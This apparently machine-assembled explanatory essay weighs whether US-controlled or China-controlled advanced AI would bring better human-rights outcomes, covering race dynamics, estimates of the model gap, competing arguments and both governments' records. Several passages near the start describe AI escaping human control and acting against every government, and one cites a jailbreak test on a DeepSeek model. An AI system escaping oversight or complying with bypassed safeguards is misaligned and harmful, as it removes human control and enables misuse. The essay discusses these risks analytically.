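# Would AI controlled by the United States or by China lead to better human-rights and political outcomes?

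## What is being compared, and when would the difference matter?

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems. American officials and executives often argue that the United States must reach the most powerful systems first, because an outcome led by Washington would be freer and fairer than one led by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), China's sole ruling party. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". Anthropic (2026) made the companies' case in *2028*, arguing that democracies should be in front because the political system in which the most advanced AI first appears will shape the rules for how everyone uses it. Anthropic makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

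In April 2025 Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* on the discussion forum LessWrong, asking whether anyone had justified that assumption. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can do; "CCP" is the Chinese Communist Party, and "USG" is the US government.) Tomás B. thought it was probably wrongheaded to frame AI development as a race but accepted the framing for the sake of argument, and asked what life would be like for a foreigner if either country got an AGI that served its national interest. Nearly four in five people are citizens of neither country, so most people would face the question as foreigners and could not answer it by saying that their own side should win.

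### What kind of AI

"AGI" is a vague term, and two others are more useful here. Transformative AI is AI that can do most economically and militarily important work, changing society as much as industrialisation did. Anthropic describes it as a "country of geniuses in a data center" and expects it by 2028. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. A government could run its tax offices, police and factories on transformative AI and still face rivals it can't coerce. The more extreme scenarios, in which one country dominates all the others, mostly require superintelligence.

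Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its controllers intend. An aligned system is not necessarily a good one, because one controlled by a secret police force would be very effective at repression. If alignment fails badly enough, the result is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the will of every government and company and nobody can stop them.

The last term is decisive strategic advantage, a military and economic superiority so large that no rival could resist its holder. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) surveys expert statements and reconstructs how a small lead might turn into such an advantage. In this scenario, AI systems take over most of the work of AI research. Progress then depends much more on how good a country's AI already is than on how many human experts it employs, so the leader pulls further ahead. The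 leader uses this research capacity to develop cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence, and tightly coordinated drone swarms. It then uses or threatens to use its advantage to shut down every other AI programme, which makes its position permanent.

Any of these steps could fail. A shortage of chips or electricity might slow research no matter how capable the AI is (believers reply that the AI would design better chips), and nobody has shown that a nuclear power can be disarmed this way. A commenter on the June 2026 LessWrong essay *China won't win the AI race* complained that people who invoke decisive advantage have barely examined it. The commenter thought industrial capacity was a more likely source of military superiority, and one that would leave the enemy's nuclear missiles working. The complaint seems fair. Amadori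 and colleagues describe what people believe, drawing partly on company executives and strategy essays, and those beliefs still need testing.

### Three meanings of "controlled by"

"AI controlled by China" might mean that Chinese companies built it, that Chinese law governs what it may do, or that the Chinese government gives it orders. Any one of these can be true without the others. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the Chinese company Moonshot's plan to release its Kimi K3 model as open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and alter them. A copy running in a hospital in São Paulo would be Chinese-built, with whatever tendencies its training left in it, but the Chinese government could not inspect it or switch it off.

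A government can also constrain AI companies heavily without directing what their models do. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, describes an example. In January 2026 Washington approved sales to China of the H200, one of the best AI chips from the American firm Nvidia. Chinese AI companies wanted to buy it, but Beijing told them to hold off in order to protect Chinese chipmakers.

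Even the country a model was built in can be unclear. 80,000 Hours also reports that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases of hard drives to train a Chinese model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips.

The distinction matters because people switch between these meanings without noticing. The argument that American laboratories do more safety research is about where the engineers work. Arguments based on courts and a free press are about how AI is regulated, and comparisons of Xi Jinping with Donald Trump are about who commands it. All of these appear in the replies to Tomás B., and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. A government that leaves AI to private companies today might also take over the technology once it starts to look like a weapon.

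### When nationality matters

If humans lose control of AI, it hardly matters which country built it, because the system would obey neither the CCP nor the US Constitution. Amadori and colleagues use the term "extinction doctrine" for the prediction that superintelligence will escape human control and humanity will die out or permanently lose its say. Nationality matters here only insofar as one country's laboratories and regulators are likelier to let this happen. One reply to Tomás B. insisted on asking whether a country's companies seem likely to produce an aligned superintelligence before asking what its leaders would do with one.

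Now suppose that AI stays under control and no one gains a decisive lead. The United States and China both have transformative AI and keep their nuclear weapons, and neither can dictate to the other. Which country controls the AI would then matter mostly within those two countries and in states that depend on one of them for AI, weapons or money. People in Ohio and Sichuan would feel the full effect, while people in a country that can choose among several suppliers would be affected much less.

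The history of nuclear weapons is a rough guide to how much being first would matter in such a world. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the Second World War would surely have gone differently had Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union built the bomb first. It is less clear that being second, third or fourth to build it made as much difference during the Cold War.

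If one side gains a decisive strategic advantage, the character of its government will matter to everyone. Dissidents will have no rival power to flee to, no foreign state will be strong enough to impose sanctions, and borders will no longer limit the government's abuses. The winning government may also differ from the one its supporters had in mind because, as Amadori and colleagues note, a state that wins an AI race may not remain internally stable.

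An intermediate outcome is also possible, in which one country's economic and industrial advantage compounds over many years but never becomes absolute. The commenter on *China won't win the AI race* thought many governments and investors expect roughly this. The leading country's influence would spread well beyond its dependants, but others would still have some room to refuse.

People who fear domination and people who fear loss of control both expect superintelligence soon, and both expect it to be overwhelmingly powerful. They disagree about whether its operators will be able to control it. So anyone who says that China must not win because the winner takes everything is also assuming that the winner will be able to control what it has built, and that assumption needs a separate argument.

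### The interval between them

Hardly anyone faces a choice between an American AGI and a Chinese one. Another reply to Tomás B. described a more realistic choice, between AGI in the United States with China six to 12 months behind and the same with China three to six months behind. Export controls, tighter security at laboratories and a deliberate slowdown all work by changing that gap. However large the moral difference between the two governments, a policy's effect is limited to what a few months' change in the gap can make.

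If a balance of power holds, a lead of a few months would probably matter little. Chinese citizens would live under the same government whether its AI arrived in March or in September. The same lead could matter far more if AI quickly automates AI research. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*, as saying that a lead of "mere months" could prove decisive. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it also says that the competition has no finish line. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer.

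Most recent estimates put China's best models six to nine months behind the best American ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. It used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate how hard each question was and how able each model was, then compared each country's best models over time. DeepSeek claimed a gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The estimate from 80,000 Hours in late 2026 was six and a half months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that the gap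 may reach nine.

Other observers think the lead has gone. Axios suggested in July that Kimi K3 might have wiped it out. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October.

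Those percentages are differences in score, and a small difference in score can correspond to a long delay. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of science questions, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private software test, whose tasks the developers could not have trained on, the scores were 44% and 78%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a similar gap in British and American government tests of writing software exploits, where Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%. Those tests measured only hacking skill, so they can't settle how large the overall gap is, but the estimates in months look like a better guide to it than the percentages. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months since January 2026, but that isn't an estimate of the gap between the two countries,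 because both have companies that release each kind.

The American lead is far larger in compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run AI. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much compute as China and makes about 50 times as much. The two ratios differ because China buys, rents and smuggles American chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027.

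Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on compute alone. Much of the difference between that estimate and the actual lag comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to millions of questions. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap. The current gap therefore depends a good deal on what American companies and officials allow.

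It also measures only models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay, separates compute, models and applications, and predicts that China will do best at applications, meaning the use of AI in factories, robots and weapons. A country half a year behind in models could still match its rival in what its police and army can do.

### What counts as better

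The obvious standards for this comparison are the two treaties that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966 to turn human rights into binding law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers freedom from torture and arbitrary arrest, fair trials, speech, assembly and genuine elections. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, trade unions, social security, health, education and an adequate standard of living.

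The United States and China have each ratified a different covenant. The United States ratified the civil and political covenant in 1992 but has never ratified the economic and social covenant, which it signed in 1977. China ratified the economic and social covenant in 2001 but has not ratified the civil and political covenant, which it signed in 1998.

Both governments attached limits to the covenants they ratified. The United States declared that the civil and political covenant would not by itself give people claims they could bring in American courts, and China made the right to form trade unions subject to Chinese law. Ratification shows which standards each government was willing to accept, but it is weak evidence of how that government behaves. Judging either country only by the covenant it prefers would fix the result in advance. The economic covenant also ties a state's duties to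 its available resources, so a government that AI had made enormously rich would owe its people far more than it does now.

Two further standards matter because of what advanced AI might do. One is how a government treats outsiders, meaning both foreigners and people within its borders whom it doesn't count as fully its own. This is what Tomás B. was asking about, and it matters most if one side comes to dominate. The other is whether voters, courts, a rival faction or pressure from abroad can correct mistakes. A government with a poor record may be safer than one with a better record if only the first can be removed, particularly if AI could bring lock-in, an arrangement so secure that nobody inside or outside can change it.

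People will weigh these outcomes differently, and more evidence about either country won't resolve that disagreement. One person replying to Tomás B. favoured China because they considered distributing wealth fairly at least 100 times more important than American free speech. Someone with the opposite priorities could accept every factual claim in that reply and still prefer the United States.

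## What are the arguments for preferring the United States, China or neither?

People who agree on which outcomes are good can still disagree about which government is more likely to produce them. Each position depends on a few premises, and a reader can reject one premise without rejecting the others.

### The case for the United States

Anthropic's *2028* is the fullest recent version of the American case. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, makes much of the same argument in his own essays. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an earlier version in 2024. Together they rely on roughly five premises:

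- A1. The country that builds the most advanced AI shapes the rules for how everyone uses it, and those rules reflect its political system.
- A2. Elected governments answer to their citizens, so they are likelier to write rules that protect people's rights.
- A3. Autocrats have always needed human enforcers, who are limited in number and sometimes refuse orders. Advanced AI removes that limit.
- A4. Advanced AI will arrive within a few years and will quickly give the leading country a large military and economic advantage.
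- A5. American companies take more care than Chinese ones to make AI safe.

Anthropic imagines two versions of 2028 to explain how the technical leader would come to set the rules (A1). In the version it wants, American models are one to two years ahead, so China doesn't match the 2028 American models until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world economy runs on American AI. Other governments join the American side because it has the best technology, and the growing coalition sets the rules. In the version it fears, Chinese models are only a few months behind and much cheaper. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, and Beijing gains influence over the governments that depend on them.

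The United States is still slightly ahead in the detailed version of that second scenario, although Anthropic's summary also mentions China overtaking it. The paper therefore mostly compares a large American lead with near-parity. It contains little about a world that China dominates, which many people have in mind when they say China must not win.

Anthropic mostly asserts, rather than argues, that elected governments are the safer custodians of AI (A2). The claim is also incomplete for foreigners, who can't vote in American elections. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't by itself make the country a threat to others. Amodei concedes that Chinese citizens are the most likely victims of Chinese repression. Anthropic's partial answer is that China exports its surveillance technology, which helps autocrats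 elsewhere stifle dissent. But foreigners would still want to know how each government behaves abroad, and a democracy can behave badly there.

The premise about enforcers (A3) is the most distinctive part of the argument. A dictator needs people to read letters, guard prisons and fire on crowds. There are never enough of them to watch everyone, and some will leak information, desert or refuse orders. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that people's reluctance to carry out such orders has limited how repressive autocracies can be, and that AI would remove this limit. He also argued that this could happen without anyone conquering the world, because several powers could hold each other in check while each repressed its own population, which would have no comparable AI to defend itself. A3 therefore does not depend on anyone gaining a decisive strategic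 advantage.

The strongest rhetoric concerns the size and speed of the advantage (A4). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a country with 100 million AI geniuses putting 10 million to work on military strategy, 10 million on drone manufacture, 10 million on weapons research and so on. He writes that a country three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Most current estimates put the US lead at six to nine months, so the comparison assumes a much larger lead than the United States has. Aschenbrenner was even more alarmed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes his claim that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and describes his call for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and power stations to beat China.

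On safety (A5), Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of last year. CAISI found that a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The difference is large, but the test measured whether strangers can misuse a model. It did not measure whether a more powerful system would escape its developers, or what either government would order it to do.

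### Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to the paper within about two weeks in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of ChinAI, his newsletter on Chinese AI. Much of his reply disputes Anthropic's claim that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, those like electricity that are useful almost everywhere, and found that all of them spread slowly. Armies took decades to electrify, and the main gains came in communications, transport and logistics rather than in the kind of striking new weapon that worries Anthropic.

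He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States. China has strong cloud-computing companies, yet its businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI spreads as earlier technologies did, both countries will spend a decade or more learning to use it, and a lead of a few months in models will matter very little.

A natural objection is that none of those technologies could do research. Electricity could not design a better generator or work out how to rearrange a factory's machines, but AI may do the equivalent by automating AI research, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Ding accepts that this could make AI different, but he points to an early case in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and they had to change their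 own jobs to designing environments and feedback loops for AI agents. Ding asks how long the same adjustment would take across a whole economy or army.

One of his readers replied that he had given recursive self-improvement a single sentence and otherwise dismissed it. The criticism seems right, because a sample of technologies that couldn't do research is a weak guide to one that can, and a better AI agent might take over the chore of cleaning up after an earlier one. Amodei says that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That is very fast adoption, but few organizations are as keen to adopt AI as AI companies. An army also has to buy hardware, retrain people and test weapons that could kill its own side, and better research won't speed up all of these equally.

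Ding also complains that the predicted date keeps moving. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's paper now gives 2028. A slip of a year or two does little to discredit a forecast like this, but it matters for a policy that depends on the next two years being decisive.

Slow adoption weakens the claim about military and economic advantage (A4) more than the claim about human enforcers (A3). A police force that already has cameras, phone records and a central database could apply a better model to them without waiting for the rest of the country to reorganise. How quickly factories adopted electric motors is therefore weak evidence of how quickly such a police force could use AI.

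Ding also objects that Anthropic offers only two futures, a commanding American lead or "authoritarian AI leadership", and that neither resembles how companies build AI products. The American start-up Perplexity lets its subscribers use the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and it previously offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove the Chinese censorship. The retrained model weakens the idea that technology carries its builder's political system with it (A1).

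The underlying charge is technological determinism, the belief that a technology brings a political system with it. Ding quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who point out that American officials once expected the internet to spread democracy. It failed to liberate China, Russia or Iran. They see no better reason to expect Chinese-designed internet infrastructure to make free countries repressive. The comparison weakens both of Anthropic's scenarios. If Chinese AI wouldn't turn Brazil into a dictatorship, American AI probably wouldn't turn Saudi Arabia into a democracy, which would remove much of the promised benefit of American leadership.

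None of this applies if the leading country gains a decisive strategic advantage, because it could then force others to obey rather than rely on its technology to persuade them. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the idea that AI development has a point after which rivals can't catch up, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. It also estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12 to 14 months to two to three months, while Washington was tightening its chip controls.

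That estimate is at the low end, and four years is a long time if Amodei is even roughly right about what a three-year lead would do. The United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union, but this is less reassuring than it looks because it had few bombs in those years, and bombs can't build more bombs the way AI could help build more AI. The Lowy Institute commentary adds that it also matters whether the two countries are already in a fight for survival.

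### The case for China

English-language writers make the case for China less often. Those who do tend to argue from results, where the American case argues from elections and law:

- C1. Over recent decades the Chinese government has improved its people's lives far more than the American government has improved the lives of Americans.
- C2. The CCP is committed to "common prosperity", its slogan for sharing wealth more evenly, so it would spread the gains from AI widely.
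- C3. The CCP can control billionaires and large companies, so the owners of AI could not take over the state.
- C4. China has fought fewer foreign wars than the United States in recent decades, so foreigners would have less to fear from it.

Some people also argue that the Chinese Communist Party would stop a dangerous AI project sooner than Washington would, because it is so anxious about losing power. That argument is about how each country would conduct the race to develop AI, which is a separate question from how it would use AI that worked.

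China's growth (C1) is the hardest of these facts to dismiss. In the late 1970s its income per person was a fraction of the average in sub-Saharan Africa, and people who grew up in villages without electricity now write software. Critics answer that the party merely stopped the policies that had impoverished the country under Mao Zedong. This gives the party too little credit, since Russia also gave up central planning and did much worse.

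But South Korea and Taiwan grew very fast too, under right-wing dictatorships that later gave way to democracy. China's record therefore shows that its government can carry out economic reform, but not that one-party communist rule was necessary for it. The record also may not carry over to an economy run by AI. China grew by moving enormous numbers of people into more productive work, so the party needed those people, but it could grow rich without them if machines did the work.

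Common prosperity (C2) is a stated aim, and governments of every kind state generous aims, so the premise depends on how China actually taxes and spends. China has fought fewer wars than the United States recently (C4), but that may not continue. For most of that time China was much weaker than the United States, and a country may behave differently once no other country can stop it.

Amodei also takes seriously the danger from billionaires (C3). He cites the East India Company as a business that took on some of the powers of a state, and worries that AI will be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments. The CCP's control over business protects the state from tycoons by leaving nobody outside the party with the power to restrain it, so C3 does little to reassure someone who mainly fears the state.

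*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* gives a fairly generous picture of a Chinese-led future, though its Australian writer ends up opposing it. The writer expects the average person's welfare to be fairly high, because rulers whom nobody could overthrow would have less reason to police speech, and a superintelligence might plan an economy well enough to avoid disasters like Mao's Great Leap Forward, which ended in mass famine. The writer admits that secure dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control, and that free speech is worth less if it can't change anything.

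This optimism depends partly on the essay's fairly utilitarian approach, which judges outcomes by total welfare. The essay gives the persecution of Tibetans and Uyghurs little weight because most of the trillions of people in such a future would be culturally Han Chinese. One reason it gives is that the state may have forcibly assimilated the minorities by then. Under the human-rights covenants, forced assimilation would be one of the worst things about this future, and hardly a reason to worry less. The writer agrees that anyone who values rights or democracy for their own sake should be considerably more pessimistic.

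The essay's deciding reason for preferring the United States is the possibility of moral progress. It argues that today's moral beliefs are probably wrong in ways nobody has yet noticed, and that open societies are better at noticing such errors. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage and does far better by this standard, so the essay blames the CCP's system of government rather than Chinese culture. This argument differs from Anthropic's and could hold even if all five of the premises above were false.

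### The case for neither

People who prefer neither country usually accept the premise about human enforcers (A3) and apply it to both of them:

- N1. People who reach the top of either system have usually wanted power badly and worked hard to keep it.
- N2. Laws and elections restrain them because they need other people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and taxpayers.
- N3. Advanced AI would let any government do without that cooperation.
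- N4. Whoever controlled such AI would therefore entrench himself, whatever the constitution said.

Amodei accepts much of this. He warns that a fully automated drone army in a democracy could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he advised democracies in January to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. The Decoder reports that his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

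Amodei's proposed safeguards would target the step from N3 to N4. Courts or a legal panel might control an off switch for autonomous weapons. Congress would ban domestic use of those weapons and stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk, which current law allows. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI advice as good as the government's own. Amodei is proposing these limits because the United States hasn't adopted them, and the case for preferring it would be strongest if it did.

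N4 is too strong as a universal claim. American presidents have handed over power many times, and an aspiring dictator in Washington would have to get past judges, state governments and elections before AI made them irrelevant. China's leader faces no comparable obstacles. But even a small risk adds up if a seizure of power would be permanent. If the chance of one is 1% in each four-year presidential term, the chance of avoiding one for *n* terms is 0.99^*n*, which falls below one half after 69 terms, or 276 years. The real risk probably wouldn't be constant. It might be much higher while AI is first replacing soldiers and officials, and fall afterwards if the country had built good safeguards by then.

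The June 2026 LessWrong essay reached a similar conclusion by comparing the two countries' conduct. Its writer, a citizen of an American ally, had assumed that China must not win, but concluded that a Chinese victory was unlikely and wouldn't be much worse. Much of the essay compares Anthropic's list of Chinese abuses with the American record. Washington also hacks foreign governments, uses AI to strengthen its armed forces, and has shown itself open to using AI for mass surveillance. The United States has been the world's largest economy for decades without sharing its wealth very evenly, so the writer expected American AI to entrench an oligarchy. If pushed, the writer still leaned slightly towards the United States.

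Readers objected that the current administration is not the same as the American state, which changes its leaders often. The writer replied that American foreign policy changes much less than the country's presidents do. In the same discussion, the writer admitted dropping a fuller projection of both countries' present behaviour, including China's treatment of the Uyghurs, because it had become unwieldy. The essay makes a good case that the United States falls short of its own claims, but it can't show that the two countries are nearly equal without examining both in similar detail.

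The essay also argues that private companies probably wouldn't stay in charge for long, since no government would leave the equivalent of the first atomic bomb in private hands. If so, the relevant comparison is between the CCP and whoever is the American president at the time, not between the CCP and the people who run American AI laboratories.

### Who gains from the race

Many people who say America must win would profit from the resulting policies. The Transformer article, which draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, traces corporate use of the argument to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official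 later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

Defence suppliers made the same case for a larger military AI budget. Over that period Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose a bill requiring safety tests on powerful models, on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. It invests mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres, which would benefit from the construction programme he had called for.

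Anthropic's interest is just as direct. It asks Washington to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, which would protect its product from imitators; to tighten export controls on chips, which would hold back its competitors; and to promote American AI abroad, which would enlarge its market. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* argues that Amodei treats the commercial race as inevitable when leaders like him choose to run it.

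These motives are a reason to give less weight to how often people repeat the claim, but they don't make it false. The companies' interests also conflict. Nvidia makes money by selling chips to China, so it says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic wants those sales stopped. Both appeal to the need to beat China, but they disagree about how to do it.

Self-interest affects which facts reach the public. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for using AI across the economy, doesn't mention AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power for a national project. American companies rarely mention these facts, which weaken the claim that the two governments are racing towards the same goal, though several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI and Beijing could change its mind. Experts who could have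 pointed this out may also have reasons to keep quiet. ChinAI notes that several former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy now work for Anthropic, and that other capable critics hope to work there.

The critics also have ties to interested parties. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic and funded some of the institutions that shaped Biden's chip controls. Anthropic says the Chinese critics who call those controls futile are mainly officials and state media, who want Washington to drop the controls.

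## What do the two governments' human-rights records show?

We can test the premise that elected governments are more likely to protect people's rights (A2) most obviously by looking at how the US and Chinese governments treat the people they already govern.

### Speech and dissent

China runs one of the world's strictest systems of censorship. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), an annual review of political rights and civil liberties by the American organisation Freedom House, describes daily instructions to editors, thousands of blocked websites and mass deletion of posts. The Committee to Protect Journalists counted at least 50 journalists in Chinese prisons in December 2025. Zhang Zhan, a citizen reporter who had already served four years for her work, was sentenced to another four in September 2025 for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". People can also be arrested for what they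 wrote abroad, as Zhang Yadi, a student, was in July 2025 over posts supporting Tibetan rights.

Americans can criticise their government with little risk of prison, and about five million joined protests against President Trump in June 2025. His administration has mostly punished critics in other ways. It revoked hundreds of visas, and Freedom House reports that some of the revocations followed non-violent remarks about the war in Gaza or the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. It barred the Associated Press from presidential events for continuing to use the name Gulf of Mexico. It froze billions of dollars in university grants to force changes in admissions and teaching. It also investigated and brought criminal charges against people it saw as political opponents.

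Many of the targets could fight back in court. Several universities won, and four federal judges ruled for law firms that Trump had singled out for representing his opponents. Chinese dissidents have no comparable recourse, because lawyers who take such cases can be imprisoned. But even in the United States, a court victory may come too late to help. The Supreme Court often let the administration's measures stand while lawsuits continued, and some universities and media companies settled rather than wait.

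### Detention and fair trial

The United States imprisons a far larger share of its people than China does. According to the World Prison Brief, a database of official figures, it has more than 500 prisoners for every 100,000 residents, against about 120 in China. The Chinese figure leaves out people awaiting trial and people held without trial. Adding the million or more people whom China interned in Xinjiang would still leave its rate well below the American one.

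However, human-rights law doesn't set a maximum prison population. It forbids arbitrary detention and unfair trials, and China does much worse on both. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and convict more than 99% of defendants. American defendants get independent judges, but most plead guilty, often because going to trial would risk a much longer sentence.

American safeguards are weakest for people facing deportation. The number of people in immigration detention rose from about 40,000 in January 2025 to more than 65,000 by the end of the year. The Trump administration claims to have deported over 600,000 people in that time, though outside estimates are lower. In March 2025, the administration flew more than 200 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador, many of them without a court hearing. Freedom House reports "scores of lawsuits" over the administration's enforcement tactics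 and summary deportations.

### Minorities

China's treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of them live, has been far worse than anything the United States now does to its own minorities. The authorities there interned more than a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, roughly one in 13 of them. The Chinese government says they volunteered for vocational training that also curbed terrorism, but leaked government documents describe armed guards with orders to shoot anyone who escaped.

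The UN human-rights office published an assessment of Xinjiang in August 2022, based on official documents and interviews with 40 people. It found the allegations of torture, forced medical treatment and sexual violence credible, and concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups may amount to crimes against humanity. The US government had called China's actions there genocide in 2021, but the assessment did not use that word.

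The training centres had reportedly closed by 2020, but the International Trade Union Confederation says former detainees went on to prison or forced labour. The authorities have also pressed hundreds of thousands of farmers and other rural workers from minority groups into low-paid jobs far from home. Former participants describe prison-like conditions and political indoctrination. According to Freedom House, officials have forced some women in the region to be sterilised and sent children to boarding schools that teach only in Mandarin.

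Tibetan children go to such schools too. Freedom House scores Tibet separately and gave it zero out of 100 for the third year running, below North Korea (International Campaign for Tibet, *Freedom House report shows no reprieve in intense repression in Tibet*, 2026). The policy may become more systematic, as a draft law on "ethnic unity" from September 2025 would further weaken protection for minority languages and religion (Nyidon, *Tibet scores zero for third consecutive year in Freedom House report*, 2026).

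Racial inequality in the United States is serious. Black Americans go to prison at much higher rates than other groups, and many states take the vote away from people with felony convictions. Several states have also made voting harder since 2013, when the Supreme Court struck down part of the Voting Rights Act. But Black Americans can vote, organise and sue over these problems, while a Uyghur in China would risk prison for doing the equivalent.

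### Political participation

Chinese citizens vote directly only for village committees and the lowest level of legislature, and officials often intimidate or detain independent candidates. The national legislature gave Xi a third term as president in 2023 with no votes against. The CCP allows eight small parties to exist as long as they accept its leadership.

The Chinese Communist Party has restricted political freedom in Hong Kong, a freer system that came under its control. After the mass protests of 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law. In 2024 a Hong Kong court sentenced 45 democracy campaigners to between four and ten years in prison over an unofficial primary election they had held to try to win a majority in the city's legislature. Hong Kong's courts and civil liberties still score well above the mainland's, but its elections score almost as badly as the mainland's.

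The American presidential election of 2024 was free and fair. The electoral system has obvious faults, including politicians who draw their own electoral districts and one donor, Elon Musk, who spent more than $280 million supporting Trump and his allies. On his first day back in office, Trump pardoned nearly everyone convicted over the 2021 attack on Congress, which was meant to stop his opponent from taking power. The pardons are a bad sign for future elections, though the opposition still governs 24 states and can win back Congress.

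### Economic and social rights

China's record is strongest on economic and social rights. The World Bank estimates that nearly 800 million Chinese people have risen above the extreme-poverty line of $1.90 a day since the late 1970s. Few changes anywhere have done more for the right to an adequate standard of living. State health insurance covers about 95% of the population, though the coverage is often limited. The United States is several times richer per person, yet about 27 million of its residents had no health insurance in 2024, and Congress has since cut Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

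China allows no independent trade unions, so it does badly on the parts of the economic covenant that would let workers bargain for themselves. Its officials describe the forced job transfers in Xinjiang as poverty alleviation, and the same programme can raise a family's recorded income while violating its rights.

### How large is the gap?

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, tries to quantify the civil and political part of this record. It asks academics and other specialists to rate several hundred features of each country's political system, such as media censorship or whether the legislature investigates the government. Five or more people typically rate each feature. A statistical model then adjusts for some raters being harsher than others and estimates a score with a margin of error.

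V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index combines an electoral score *E*, which covers elections and freedom of speech and association, with a liberal score *L*, which covers courts, legislative oversight and equal civil liberties:

LDI = 0.25*E*^1.585 + 0.25*L* + 0.5*E*^1.585*L*

Half the weight is on the product of the two, so a country needs both elections and checks on its leaders, such as good courts, to score well. For 2025, the United States has *E* = 0.74 and *L* = 0.75, which gives a score of about 0.57. China has *E* = 0.07 and *L* = 0.14, which gives 0.04.

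Freedom House uses a simpler method. Its analysts and outside advisers agree on a score from zero to four for each of 10 questions about political rights and 15 about civil liberties, then add up the scores. On an extra question, they subtract points from governments that deliberately change a region's ethnic make-up. China scored minus two for political rights because it earned one point for its efforts against corruption and lost three for its treatment of minority regions.

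| Score for 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Nord and colleagues: liberal democracy (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Electoral score | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Liberal score | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Freedom House: total (out of 100) | 81 | 9 |
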